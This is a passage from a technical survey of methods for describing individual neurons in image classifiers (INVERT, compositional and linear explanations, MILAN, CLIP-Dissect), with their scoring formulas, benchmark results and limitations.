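The choice of labels matters as much here as in Network Dissection. INVERT gave neuron 154 of the same network the label "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues knew that ImageNet networks can detect Chinese watermarks, so they added 50 images with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text. The label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The neuron is one of the three that contribute most to the class "carton".

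The INVERT paper compared the methods on neurons with a known meaning, the output neurons of three ImageNet classifiers. INVERT named the right class for 73% to 87% of them, and Network Dissection for about 19%. Network Dissection was at a disadvantage because it had to use rectangular boxes as masks and the neurons had no activation maps. The paper also tested two networks that do produce maps. On one, INVERT scored 98.8% and Network Dissection 95.1%. On the other, both scored 95.2%.

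INVERT also includes a significance test for whether images that fit the formula activate the neuron more. The test does not account for the search having picked that formula as the best of many. For a neuron unrelated to any of the 1,473 single labels, about 74 of them would still pass at the usual 5% level.

Concept induction, a method from research on formal knowledge bases, also works with image-level labels. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), a program takes images that activate a neuron, images that don't, and an ontology (a formal hierarchy of concepts), and searches for an expression that is true of all the activating images and none of the others. The ontology has about two million classes from Wikipedia, far more than Broden or ImageNet, but the program can only link them to labeled objects in the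 images. A perfect split is rarely possible for real neurons, so the program ranks expressions by how well they separate the two sets. The result can be a single concept or a combination. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), one neuron is described as "building" and another as "footboard, chain", meaning images that contain both.

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) applies the procedure to the 64 neurons of a network's dense layer, where each neuron gives one number per image. It confirms a label if at least 80% of the concept's images activate the neuron. This rejects labels that fit only a few images, but almost any label would pass for a neuron that fires on nearly every image.

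Labels of this kind also name the objects that a neuron responds to but leave out the visual properties that drive it, as with the vertical rails. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) criticizes earlier concept induction for this and builds the background knowledge from numerical measurements of image patches instead of object names.

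### Below the highest activations

Like Network Dissection, Mu and Andreas's method covers only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended it to the rest. They use a clustering algorithm to sort a neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges, then search for a separate three-concept formula for each range. The original search would take over an hour per neuron. They cut this to under two minutes by first estimating the highest IoU each formula could reach and skipping those that can't have the highest score.

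| Activation range (ResNet-18) | Mean IoU | Neurons with a default formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The default formulas are combinations such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues found the same formulas in untrained networks, so they are not evidence of what a neuron has learned. The lowest activation range has the best IoU but the least informative descriptions. Activations in that range and common colors both cover large areas, so they overlap heavily.

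The higher activation ranges are more useful. Neuron 455 responds to streets, in increasingly specific contexts as its activation rises. Neuron 368 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. The researchers count about 85% of neurons as polysemantic when all five ranges are included, but caution that this judgment is subjective. The standard for calling a neuron monosemantic is also strict, since a single unrelated formula is enough to make it polysemantic.

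Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, also wanted to describe the whole range of activations. To show why this matters, they set each neuron in a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's loss and accuracy changed on 50,000 images. The 100 images that activate a neuron most account for only 1.5% of its total effect on average, and the top 10% of images account for 31%.

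Their descriptions are weighted sums of concepts. The predicted activation on image x is

s(x) = w₁ P(c₁|x) + w₂ P(c₂|x) + …,

where P(c|x) is the probability that concept c is present in the image and w is its weight. The probabilities come either from ImageNet's labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. Oikarinen and Weng fit the weights on 70% of the images. At each step, their program tries the ten most promising concepts and adds the best one. It stops after ten concepts, or when another would raise the correlation with the real activations by less than 0.02 on a further 10% of the images. The last 20% are for testing.

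For neuron 136 of the ResNet-50, the largest terms are 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. At lower activations, the neuron responds to dogs and similar animals, a response that earlier methods miss. Unlike a logical formula, a weighted sum can describe a neuron that responds strongly to one thing and weakly to another. But it has no equivalent of AND. If a neuron fires for beds only in bedrooms, the sum will also predict some activation for a bed in a shop and for a bedroom without a bed.

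### Does a longer description explain more?

IoU can't fall when the maximum length of a formula grows, because the search can always keep the shorter one. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, note that with no limit on length it would approach 1. They write the score in a form that also shows how little a new concept has to contribute. Let N be the area where the neuron fires, I the part of the formula's area inside N, and E the part outside. Then

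IoU = I / (N + E).

Suppose OR adds a region with i pixels inside N and e pixels outside. The new score is (I + i) / (N + E + e), which is higher than the old one exactly when i/e exceeds the old IoU. At an IoU of 0.06, about the mean for single concepts, a new concept raises the score if roughly 6% of its pixels lie where the neuron fires. This overlap is still more than ten times the 0.5% expected by chance, so the gains are probably not all noise. But it is a weak requirement for adding a word to a description, and a rare concept can meet it because of a handful of images.

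A better search finds formulas that fit only slightly better. La Rosa and Gilpin developed an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best formula of up to three concepts. The beam search had returned a different formula for 9% of the neurons they tested in a ResNet-18, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161. For the ResNet neurons where the two formulas differed, using the best one raised the average IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077.

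Some formulas also suggest more than the data can support. One neuron got "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which sounds as if the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no such scenes. The formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" has exactly the same IoU without implying this. A longer formula has more untested parts, and IoU can't show which ones they are.

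Tests on new images are more informative. When Oikarinen and Weng fixed the number of concepts in their weighted sums, going from four to five raised the correlation on the test images from 0.355 to 0.377 with SigLIP's probabilities, and from 0.296 to 0.314 with ImageNet's labels. The fifth concept therefore still improves the description, though only slightly.

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the kinds of complex description on neurons from two networks, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, which is a transformer. A SigLIP model predicted each neuron's activations from its description, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations.

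| Description | Concepts | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 3 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Clustered compositional | 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Clustered compositional | 15 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| INVERT | 3 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Linear, ImageNet labels | 4.4 / 2.0 on average | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Linear, SigLIP | 4.7 / 1.8 on average | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The number of concepts in a description clearly doesn't determine its ranking. Clustered descriptions with 15 concepts do worse than INVERT with three, and Oikarinen and Weng complain that 15 concepts interacting in complicated ways are hard to understand. In the transformer, the linear descriptions rank first with about two concepts. The three-concept formulas of Mu and Andreas also barely improve on Network Dissection, whose single concepts scored 0.12 on the ResNet-50 in the same kind of test. The formulas may do better on networks trained on scenes,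 since Broden suits those better than ImageNet networks.

The test favors the linear method in two ways. First, its program chooses concepts by how much they improve the correlation, which is also the final score, while the other methods maximize IoU or AUC. Second, one SigLIP model supplied the probabilities behind the winning descriptions, and the test used a larger SigLIP model to evaluate them. If both models make the same errors on a word, a wrong description can get a good score.

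Oikarinen and Weng, who invented the linear method and also took part in the 2026 comparison, had checked the second problem by using a CLIP model as the judge. The SigLIP version's score on the ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30, more than any other method's. The score of the version with ImageNet labels fell from 0.29 to 0.25, so about half of SigLIP's advantage over human labels disappeared. Both still beat CLIP-Dissect, which scored 0.17 even though it gets its labels from a CLIP model. The linear method's first place therefore seems sound, though the size of its lead is less certain. A one-concept version of it also came first when people did the judging.

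Even the best descriptions explain only about 14% of the variance in a neuron's activations (a correlation of 0.38). Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well the network still performed. On a scale where 0 means no better than always using the neuron's average and 1 means a perfect substitute, the SigLIP version scored 0.07. They suspect that much of the problem lies in the neurons, many of which may have no simple description of readable length.

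## Training a captioner to describe neurons

Logical formulas still consist of words from a fixed list. If the list has no word for vertical rails, no formula can name them, although a person looking at the images could. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues therefore collected sentences that people had written about neurons and trained a model to write such sentences about other neurons. They call the method MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons).

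MILAN starts from a neuron's 15 exemplar images, each with a mask over the region where the neuron fires. One model generates sentences that a person might write about these regions. A second model estimates how common each sentence is among descriptions of neurons. MILAN then picks a sentence that fits the images and would not fit just any neuron.

### The descriptions it learns from

Hernandez and colleagues built their own dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, from the neurons of seven networks. Existing caption datasets were unsuitable because each caption describes one whole scene, whereas a neuron description has to state what parts of 15 different images have in common.

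| Network | Task | Training images | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Classification | ImageNet (objects) | 1,152 |
| AlexNet | Classification | Places365 (scenes) | 1,376 |
| ResNet-152 | Classification | ImageNet | 3,904 |
| ResNet-152 | Classification | Places365 | 3,904 |
| BigGAN | Image generation | ImageNet | 3,744 |
| BigGAN | Image generation | Places365 | 4,992 |
| DINO, a transformer | Learning without labels | ImageNet | 1,200 |

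Three workers described each neuron. To qualify, a worker had to pick the best description for two neurons from another network. Workers then summed up, in one sentence, everything inside the highlighted regions. The instructions warned that the regions might show different things, so "dog faces and cupcakes" was an acceptable answer. It would not have been acceptable in Zhou and colleagues' earlier search for a single theme.

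Annotators described some neurons in nearly the same way. For one neuron in AlexNet, the three descriptions were "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". Annotators agreed less about a neuron in ResNet-152, which they described as "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". "Long, thin objects" probably comes closest to what activates that neuron, but the dataset includes all three descriptions.

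The wording of the descriptions also changes with depth. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, adjectives fall from 24% of the words for the first layer to 10% for the fifth, while nouns rise from 38% to 46%. This fits the earlier finding that neurons in early layers respond to colors and textures, and those in later layers to objects.

### Proposing sentences

The captioner is a modified version of Show, Attend and Tell, a 2015 model that captions single photographs. The original turns a photograph into a list of feature vectors, one for each location, and writes the caption one word at a time. For each word it computes new weights for the locations, so different parts of the photograph can influence different words. Hernandez and colleagues instead used one vector for each of the 15 images.

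To compute these vectors, they run each image through a ResNet-101, an ImageNet classifier separate from the network under study. They take its activation maps at five depths, shrink the neuron's mask to the size of each map, multiply map and mask cell by cell, and add up the products. This gives one number per channel, or 3,904 per image. The shallow layers supply information about color and edges, and the deep ones about objects. The mask removes most of what lies outside the highlighted region, but not all of it, because each cell in a deep layer takes input from a wide area of the image.

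Training on MILANNOTATIONS changes only the part of the captioner that writes the sentences and leaves the ResNet-101 fixed. The captioner can describe neurons from any network that processes images, because its only inputs from that network are the 15 images and their masks. But it can only distinguish images by features that an ImageNet classifier computes.

For an exemplar set E, the captioner assigns every possible description d a probability p(d | E), an estimate of how likely a person is to write d about these regions. A beam search, which Mu and Andreas also used for formulas, extends the most promising partial descriptions word by word and returns 50 candidates.

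### Preferring specific sentences

The most probable sentence is often too general. People described one AlexNet neuron as detecting text, although it responds specifically to text on screens. Similarly, Hernandez says in MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems* (2022) that an image classifier has many neurons that detect dogs, so "dog" is accurate for a lot of them but tells a reader little about any one. A better description would be "the left side of ears on German shepherds".

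To favor such descriptions, Hernandez and colleagues use pointwise mutual information (PMI):

pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d).

Here p(d) is the probability that a person would write d about any neuron. It is estimated by a small language model trained on the text of the descriptions without the images. A description that people write about everything has a high p(d), so it loses most of its score.

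By Bayes' rule, PMI also equals log p(E | d) − log p(E), and p(E) is the same for every candidate description. The description with the highest PMI is therefore the one under which this set of images is most likely. "Text" also fits road signs and book covers, so it makes a set of 15 screens less likely than "text on screens" does.

Using PMI directly tends to produce broken sentences, because the second term penalizes common words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues weaken that term with a weight λ and apply the result only to the 50 candidates:

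wpmi(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

One of the paper's examples is a neuron that fires on grass near animals but not on grass alone. Suppose its candidate descriptions include "animals" and "grass near animals", with the invented probabilities below. The scores use natural logarithms.

| Description | Probability given the images | Probability for any neuron | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 |
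|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.30 | 0.20 | −1.20 | −0.88 | 0.41 |
| grass near animals | 0.10 | 0.001 | −2.30 | −0.92 | 4.61 |

At λ = 1, which is ordinary PMI, the specific description scores clearly higher. At λ = 0.2, the generic one still scores slightly higher, and the order flips at a λ of about 0.207.

A weight of λ = 0.2 makes it hard for a specific description to outscore a general one. A description that is k times less probable given the images must be more than k⁵ times rarer overall to score higher. "Grass near animals" is three times less probable than "animals" given the images, so it would have to be more than 243 times rarer overall, but it is only 200 times rarer. The weighted score also equals 0.8 × log p(d | E) + 0.2 × pmi(d; E), so MILAN as published is closer to ordinary captioning than its name suggests.

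PMI also favors rare wording, even when it is no more informative. For example, "canine muzzles" would get a larger bonus than "dog noses." The low weight and the restriction to 50 probable candidates keep this effect small.

### Agreement with human descriptions

To compare MILAN with other methods, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on six of the seven networks and had it describe the neurons of the one left out. They used BERTScore to measure how closely its descriptions matched the human ones. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues designed this measure for machine translation and image captions (*BERTScore*, 2019).

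BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. Each word of the generated description is matched to the most similar word in the human one, and the average of these similarities is the precision. Matching in the other direction gives the recall, and the score combines the two. Even unrelated sentences get fairly high raw scores, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score for random pairs of sentences. On this scale, unrelated sentences typically score around 0 and a perfect match scores 1. The results for MILAN appear to use the rescaled version.

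| Network left out | Logical formulas | Network Dissection | Captioner alone | MILAN | Agreement among annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The captioner alone picks the most probable sentence, so the difference between its column and MILAN's shows the effect of the PMI term, which helps on every network by 0.01 to 0.08. Part of the gain may come from sentence length. Each additional word lowers p(d | E), which biases the captioner alone toward very short descriptions, and subtracting λ log p(d) partly offsets this bias.

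The logical formulas of Mu and Andreas score almost zero, far below Network Dissection's single words, mostly because of the measure. For example, the neuron from the previous section with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" has images that share vertical rails. If a person writes "vertical rails", no word in the formula closely matches that description, and every unmatched word lowers the precision. AND, OR and NOT also have no close match in most human descriptions. The rescaling then reduces the similarity that even unrelated English phrases have to a score of about zero. The formula's logic hardly affects the score, so a formula containing "NOT blue" could even score higher when the human description mentions blue.

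Hernandez and colleagues likewise blame the formulas' low precision on their length. They add that the formulas had a smaller vocabulary because it came from a fixed set of labeled images, while Network Dissection used segmentation models that recognize more concepts. Neither reason shows that the formulas describe neurons badly, and they did slightly better than Network Dissection in the tests that compared predicted with real activations.

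MILAN has an advantage over both baselines that has little to do with neurons. It was trained on sentences by the same group of workers who wrote the reference descriptions, so it learned their style, including phrases such as "red objects" and "the edges of things". Network Dissection could only output labels from its list, which didn't include textures for this comparison.

In every row, MILAN's descriptions match the annotators' more closely than the annotators' match one another. This doesn't show that MILAN describes neurons better than people do, because a short phrase in common words can easily be closer to each of three differing sentences than those sentences are to each other. Across the generalization tests, MILAN's descriptions average 2.7 words and use about 1,000 different words, compared with 4.5 and 4,600 for the human ones. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpreting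 Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* that the constant label "depictions" scores higher than every real method on this dataset.

Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check of the captioner and the language model, not direct evidence that MILAN is a reliable interpretability tool.

### New networks and new kinds of image

A captioner trained on human descriptions saves work only if it can describe neurons in networks that nobody has annotated. Hernandez and colleagues tested this ability by splitting MILANNOTATIONS in different ways.

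| Training neurons | Test neurons | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of one network | The other 10% of that network | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| Convolutional networks | DINO (transformer) | 0.34 |
| ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | 0.30 |
| Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | 0.33 |
| Classifiers | BigGAN | 0.34 |
| BigGAN | Classifiers | 0.27 |

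How much the score drops when the captioner trains on other networks depends on the network being described. For the two BigGANs, the score is about 0.5 when the captioner trains on other neurons from the same network and 0.34 when it trains only on classifiers. For ResNet-152, training on AlexNet gives 0.28, while training on the network's own neurons gives 0.35 for the ImageNet version and 0.28 for the Places365 version. The 2,528 AlexNet neurons were therefore almost as useful for describing ResNet-152 as its own neurons.

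Transfer from BigGAN to classifiers works worst, possibly because the BigGAN annotations contain fewer of the words that a captioner needs to describe a classifier's neurons. Annotators used 1,062 different words for the 2,048 neurons in the first stage of the BigGAN trained on Places365, compared with 1,970 for the 2,048 neurons in the last stage of the ResNet-152 trained on the same dataset.

Hernandez and colleagues sort the failures into three types and give an example of each:

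- A wrong name for something new. One AlexNet neuron responds to yellow and green things, including brass instruments. MILAN calls it "noodle dishes".
- A vague description. For a BigGAN neuron that a person described as "sea life", MILAN returns "similar color patterns".
- A description of the surroundings. In one set of images the highlighted regions show the crowd, and MILAN's description is "athletes".

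The ResNet-101 features may contribute to the last of these errors, because the vectors for a region also contain some information about what is next to it. MILAN can also miss half of a neuron's behavior, as when its description of the neuron for dog faces and cupcakes leaves out the cupcakes. In a random sample of results, the description of one DINO neuron is "sewer cover, text on a sign, text on a sign, text on", apparently cut off because the captioner had reached its limit of 15 words and punctuation marks.

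All seven networks were trained on ImageNet or Places365, which consist largely of everyday photographs. The transfer tests therefore don't measure how well MILAN would do on X-rays or satellite images. *CoSy* names MILAN's dependence on MILANNOTATIONS as the method's main limitation. Someone who wanted to describe the neurons of a medical network might first have to pay people who can read the scans to write new annotations.

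Even on ordinary photographs, MILAN's lead over Network Dissection nearly disappears when people judge the descriptions. Bai and colleagues showed workers a neuron's top ten images and descriptions from four methods, then had them rate each description from 1 to 5.

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-18, Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 3.33 |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 3.14 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 3.52 |
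| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 4.14 |

Describe-and-Dissect is Bai and colleagues' own method. A general-purpose captioner describes a neuron's top images one at a time, and GPT-3.5, a large language model, summarizes the captions. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their setup put MILAN at some disadvantage. They ranked images by the neuron's average activation over the whole image, while MILAN uses the images with the highest peak activation, so some of its descriptions probably fit images that the raters never saw. Describe-and-Dissect's lead over MILAN is large enough that this difference is unlikely to explain all of it, but the order of MILAN and Network Dissection could well depend on the ranking method.

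Bai and colleagues also measured how much vague descriptions hurt classification. For each of the ten broad classes in CIFAR-10, they found the ResNet-50 neuron whose description was closest to the class name and used its activation to classify images. The average AUC was 0.59 with MILAN's descriptions and 0.70 with the team's own, where 0.5 is chance. The network was the same, so MILAN's descriptions were worse for finding the right neuron. Bai and colleagues suspect that disagreement among the annotators led MILAN's captioner to produce generic descriptions.

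### Looking for face neurons

Hernandez and colleagues argue that a method like theirs should be judged by whether it helps people learn something useful about a network. They used the descriptions to choose which neurons to switch off, including text detectors that misled a classifier, and to audit networks that were not supposed to have learned anything about human faces.

The networks in the audit come from work on privacy. Many ImageNet photographs happen to include people. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) marked and obscured the faces in the dataset and found that networks lost at most 1.0% of their accuracy. Hernandez and colleagues wanted to know whether networks trained on the blurred images still develop neurons that respond to faces.

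"Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features" compared 12 classifiers trained on ImageNet with faces blurred to the corresponding classifiers trained on the ordinary version, using MILAN to describe the same convolutional neurons in both. The researchers selected every neuron whose description contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth", then inspected the unblurred photographs that activated it most. They found 213 neurons selective for human faces in the ordinary networks and 142 in the blurred ones, a third fewer.

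MILAN's descriptions narrowed down the neurons to inspect, but they were not enough to count the face neurons. A description such as "dog noses" contains one of the search terms but has nothing to do with people. Inspection can catch that error, but a face neuron that MILAN describes as "people" or "skin" is never inspected. The totals could therefore be too low, and the difference between them is informative only if MILAN misses about the same share of face neurons in both kinds of network.

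Some neurons in the networks trained on blurred faces seemed to favor faces of a particular gender or ethnicity, though they also fired on others. Hernandez told MIT News that this was a hypothesis, and a surprising one, because "these models have never seen a human face before". At least some of the 142 neurons could have less surprising explanations. The blurred images still show animal faces, hair and the outlines of heads, and a neuron that learned to detect any of these could also fire on an unblurred human face. The audit supports the narrower conclusion that blurring faces during training doesn't stop a network from responding to them later. It would take other tests to determine whether those neurons could identify a person or affect the network's decisions.

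### What the captioner takes over from its annotators

Unlike Network Dissection, MILAN never checks a description against the neuron's activations. It uses the network under study only to collect the 15 images, then predicts what people would write about them.

This matters most for the specific descriptions that PMI is meant to encourage. We can't tell from fifteen pictures of grass near animals whether the neuron would also fire on an empty lawn. PMI doesn't help with this, because it compares a description with what people write about other neurons, not with images that don't activate this one.

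In one experiment, Hernandez and colleagues tested a description on new images. They picked a neuron that MILAN had described as responding to both animals and vehicles, and that contributes strongly to the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When they pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network classified the image as "amphibian". The test has the same weaknesses as Mu and Andreas's igloo example, but the description did lead them to a mistake that the network's accuracy would not have revealed.

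The captioner also repeats its annotators' habits. Because they often disagreed, its safest prediction is a short, general description. Bai and colleagues show a neuron that responds to dark images and that MILAN labels "nothing", presumably because some annotators wrote that when the highlighted regions looked black. The captioner does not match their use of adjectives, which make up 20% of MILAN's words and only 9% of the annotators'. This suggests that it describes color and texture when it can't identify an object.

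Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They describe MILAN's output as a partial and possibly noisy account of a neuron, based on a fixed number of images, and note that the captioner is as opaque as the network it describes. They also warn that it may behave unpredictably far from its training data and that it doesn't replace careful review by experts. Network Dissection reports a low IoU when no concept fits a neuron, but MILAN returns a sentence for every neuron, and a wrong description such as "noodle dishes" is worded as confidently as a correct one.

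A better captioner would fix only some of this. In *MAMI*, Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa and colleagues (2024) combined three ways of weighting the 15 images and retrained the model on the Places365 half of MILANNOTATIONS. The BERTScore on the three networks together rose from 0.473 to 0.481, but on each network separately, at least one of the simpler variants did better than the combination. The new model's descriptions include some things that the original missed. For a neuron whose images include rooftops and part of a pizza, the original produced "roofs and roofs" and the new one "pizza and roofs". Still, such small gains suggest that the descriptions themselves are the main limit on performance. Researchers later returned to training a model to describe activations, using large language models instead of the small captioner.

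## Naming neurons with CLIP

Oikarinen and Weng wanted a method that, unlike MILAN, needs no human descriptions of neurons. At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023, they presented CLIP-Dissect, which relies on CLIP for information about concepts.

### How CLIP compares an image with a text

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that turn their inputs into vectors of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained them on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts. Each training step takes 32,768 pairs and raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of each image with its own text, while lowering its similarity with the other texts in that step. After training, the similarity between an image and a text indicates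 how well they match. To classify an image, CLIP scores it against a list of names and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. The best version chose the correct name from ImageNet's 1,000 classes for 76.2% of images, without training on ImageNet's labeled examples.

### From images and words to a description

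CLIP-Dissect needs a network to study, a set of unlabeled probing images and a concept set. It has three steps:

1. CLIP's encoders turn every image x_i into a vector I_i and every word t_j into a vector T_j. The products P_ij = I_i · T_j form a matrix with one row per image and one column per word.
2. The network under study processes the same images. For each neuron k, the program averages the activation map over all positions and collects the averages, one per image, in an activation vector q_k.
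3. A similarity function compares q_k with each column of the matrix. The word with the highest similarity becomes the neuron's description.

The images and the words are independent of each other, so adding a concept only requires another line in a text file. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words.

The matrix is the same for every neuron, so CLIP has to process the images and words only once. This makes the method fast. Oikarinen and Weng timed four methods on five layers of a ResNet-50, using the same graphics processor:

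| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 3 min 50 s |
| MILAN | 55 min 30 s |
| Network Dissection | more than 4 hours |
| Compositional explanations | well over 14 hours |

The results depend heavily on the similarity function. Cosine similarity between q_k and a word's column works badly. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that it gives too much weight to images that don't activate the neuron. ImageNet's validation set, one of their probing datasets, has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes, so for a neuron that detects a single class, 99.9% of the entries in both vectors come from images of other classes.

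### Deriving SoftWPMI

The function they settled on starts from the weighted PMI that MILAN uses. For a word t and a neuron with exemplar set B_k,

wpmi(t, k) = log p(t | B_k) − λ log p(t).

CLIP-Dissect computes both probabilities from the matrix P. For a single image, a softmax over the concept set gives

p(t_m | x_i) = exp(a P_im) / Σ_j exp(a P_ij),

where the constant a controls how strongly the probabilities favor the best-matching words. The probability that the word fits the whole exemplar set is the product over its images:

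p(t | B_k) = Π p(t | x), for all x in B_k.

For the base rate p(t), the program averages p(t | B_j) over all neurons j in the layer. A neuron's description therefore depends partly on the other neurons in its layer.

A weakness of the product is that a single image can rule out a word. With 20,000 words, the average probability of a word is 0.00005, so one image that doesn't fit can cancel the support of several that do. Such images are hard to avoid because nobody knows in advance how many images belong in the exemplar set. If the set has 100 images from ImageNet's validation data, at least half must show something other than the class the neuron detects.

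SoftWPMI therefore gives each image a probability m_i of belonging to the exemplar set. An image that belongs contributes the factor p(t | x_i) to the product, and one that doesn't contributes a factor of 1, which changes nothing. The expected factor is

m_i p(t | x_i) + (1 − m_i) = 1 + m_i (p(t | x_i) − 1).

If the memberships are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected factors:

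E[p(t | B_k)] = Π (1 + m_i (p(t | x_i) − 1)), over all probing images.

SoftWPMI is the logarithm of this expression, minus λ log p(t), where the base rate p(t) is again averaged over the layer. If every m_i is 0 or 1, SoftWPMI reduces to ordinary weighted PMI.

In an invented example, a neuron responds to lamps and the concept set contains only "lamp" and "bed". One of the three images shows a bedroom with a small lamp, and CLIP gives nearly all of that image's probability to "bed".

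| Image | Activation | p(lamp) | p(bed) | Membership | Soft factor, lamp | Soft factor, bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.901 | 0.109 |
| Floor lamp | 8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.902 | 0.118 |
| Bedroom | 5 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.70 | 0.301 | 0.999 |
| Product | | 0.0008 | 0.0100 | | 0.244 | 0.013 |

With all three images fully in the exemplar set, "bed" beats "lamp" by a factor of 12, because the bedroom outweighs the two clear pictures of lamps. With soft membership, the bedroom can lower the score of "lamp" by at most about 70%, and "lamp" wins by a factor of 19. If the averages over the layer's neurons are 0.05 for "lamp" and 0.20 for "bed", then with λ = 1 and natural logarithms, the final scores are 1.59 for "lamp" and −2.74 for "bed".

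In the real method, membership falls linearly from 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. These values make more sense as weights than as probabilities, which would mean that the hundredth image almost certainly belongs and the next one certainly doesn't. An image's factor can't fall below 1 − m_i, which is 0.002 for the top image and 0.03 for the hundredth. While a word's probability is well below these limits, the score rises almost in proportion to it, about 15 times as fast for the top image as for the hundredth. SoftWPMI is then closer to a weighted sum of CLIP's probabilities than to a requirement that the word fit every image.

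### The test on output neurons

Nobody knows the correct description of a hidden neuron. Oikarinen and Weng therefore tested their method on a classifier's final layer, where each neuron stands for one class and the class name is the correct answer. For the 1,000 output neurons of a ResNet-50, with ImageNet's validation images and its class names as the concept set, they got these results:

| Similarity function | Neurons given the right class name |
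|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 15.9% |
| Rank reorder | 89.8% |
| Weighted PMI | 87.0% |
| SoftWPMI | 95.0% |

Rank reorder rearranges a neuron's activations into the order of CLIP's scores for a word and measures how much this changes the list. It does nearly as well as the probabilistic functions, which means that much of the improvement over cosine similarity doesn't depend on PMI.

The list of 20,000 common words can't be scored this way, because it lacks class names such as "sea lion". For that list, Oikarinen and Weng used a sentence encoder to measure how similar each description was to the class name. The average similarity was 0.53 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.28 for MILAN. With Network Dissection's vocabulary, CLIP-Dissect's similarity fell to 0.42, so the larger word list explains only part of its lead.

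A comparison on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 is more even because both methods used Broden's images and concepts. Of the 267 output neurons whose class names appear in Broden, CLIP-Dissect named 155 (58%) correctly and Network Dissection 117 (44%). Oikarinen and Weng point out that the task favors Network Dissection because it uses Broden's human labels and CLIP-Dissect does not. But output neurons have no activation maps, which puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage here too.

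### What this implies for hidden neurons

The 95% result comes from a multiple-choice test in which the right answer is always on the list. Training has pushed each output neuron to fire for exactly one of the listed classes, and most of the images that activate it strongly are likely to show that class or something similar. CLIP then only has to recognize the class from up to 100 pictures, which is easier than recognizing it from one. The test shows that the similarity function matters, since the same CLIP scores yield 16% or 95% depending on the function. It shows much less about how well the method names neurons that respond to a texture, part of an object or several unrelated things.

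Oikarinen and Weng also tuned settings on these neurons. For ordinary weighted PMI, they chose a = 2, λ = 0.6 and 28 exemplar images because these values worked best on the final layer of ResNet-50, the layer used in the test. For SoftWPMI, they report that rank-based memberships worked best, a comparison they probably made on the same neurons. Tuning a few settings can't explain a score of 95% on 1,000 neurons, and the method also did well on the Places365 network. The larger concern is that settings suited to neurons with about 50 matching images each may not suit hidden neurons, some of which match thousands of images and others only a handful.

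More direct evidence comes from ratings of hidden neurons. Two evaluators rated descriptions of 500 random neurons, 50 from each of five layers in each of two networks. They looked at the ten images that most activated each neuron and judged whether the description matched them. "Yes" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. In a later study on Mechanical Turk, three workers rated each description from 1 to 5, for up to 200 neurons per layer.

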